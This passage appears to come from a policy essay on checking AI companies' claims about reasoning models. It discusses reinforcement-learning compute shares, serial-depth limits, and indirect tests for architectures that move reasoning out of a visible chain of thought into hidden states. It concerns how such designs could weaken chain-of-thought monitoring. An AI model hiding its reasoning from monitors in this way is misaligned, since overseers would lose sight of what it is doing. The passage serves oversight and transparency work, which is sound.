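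The product test is the easiest to check, and the claim would almost certainly fail it today. The current flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all reason, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always do. For the claim to hold, two of the ten companies would have to go back to a flagship with no reasoning.

Nobody outside the companies can check the training claim in this way. OpenAI's system card for Astra doesn't give reinforcement learning's share of the computing. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations, but that figure combines all the training stages. The 5% threshold comes from R1, whose reinforcement learning took between about 5% and 17% of its combined training compute, depending on the estimate. Companies would have to include the computing used to generate attempts, since that is a large part of reinforcement learning's computing.

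A low share wouldn't settle the training claim by itself. R1 shows that a fairly small training stage can make a large difference, and the share would fall if companies expanded pre-training. A share below 1% would be strong evidence against the claim only if the flagship model reasoned about as well before reinforcement learning as after it. Companies could publish that comparison too.

For the text claim, the proposed limit of 100,000 steps is much stricter than Roger's 100,000 operations because the units differ. Sheffield and colleagues count every elementary step, or 86 per layer for the 60-layer network used as an example earlier, while Roger counts four per layer. His limit is equivalent to about 2.2 million of their steps. The proposed limit is equivalent to about 1,160 layers, just under ten times the depth of a 120-layer GPT-4, where Arike begins to worry. It still leaves plenty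 of room for ordinary progress, since no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

Companies should give the figure both for one token and for a whole maximum-length answer. If the figure for the whole answer is much larger, the model is passing hidden states from token to token, so a small number of loops is not reassuring.

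Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a tool for calculating the depth, and Sheffield and colleagues say that current AI models can work out a good bound from a description of the architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests how companies could report the depth without revealing their designs. They could state it as a multiple of an open model's depth, and outside evaluators could check the figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. The reports would cover internal models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, so they would catch a switch like the one in *AI 2027*, where the company never releases the model.

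Until companies agree to this, outsiders can look for indirect signs. Redwood Research proposes comparing a new design's effect on answers given without a chain of thought to its effect on the model's overall performance. If answers without a chain of thought improve far more than past models would suggest, the design may be moving reasoning out of the text. Astra, which overtook the "Think Fast" projection within three months, is an obvious candidate for this comparison. But better pre-training also improves answers without a chain of thought, so even a large jump couldn't replace a published figure for depth.
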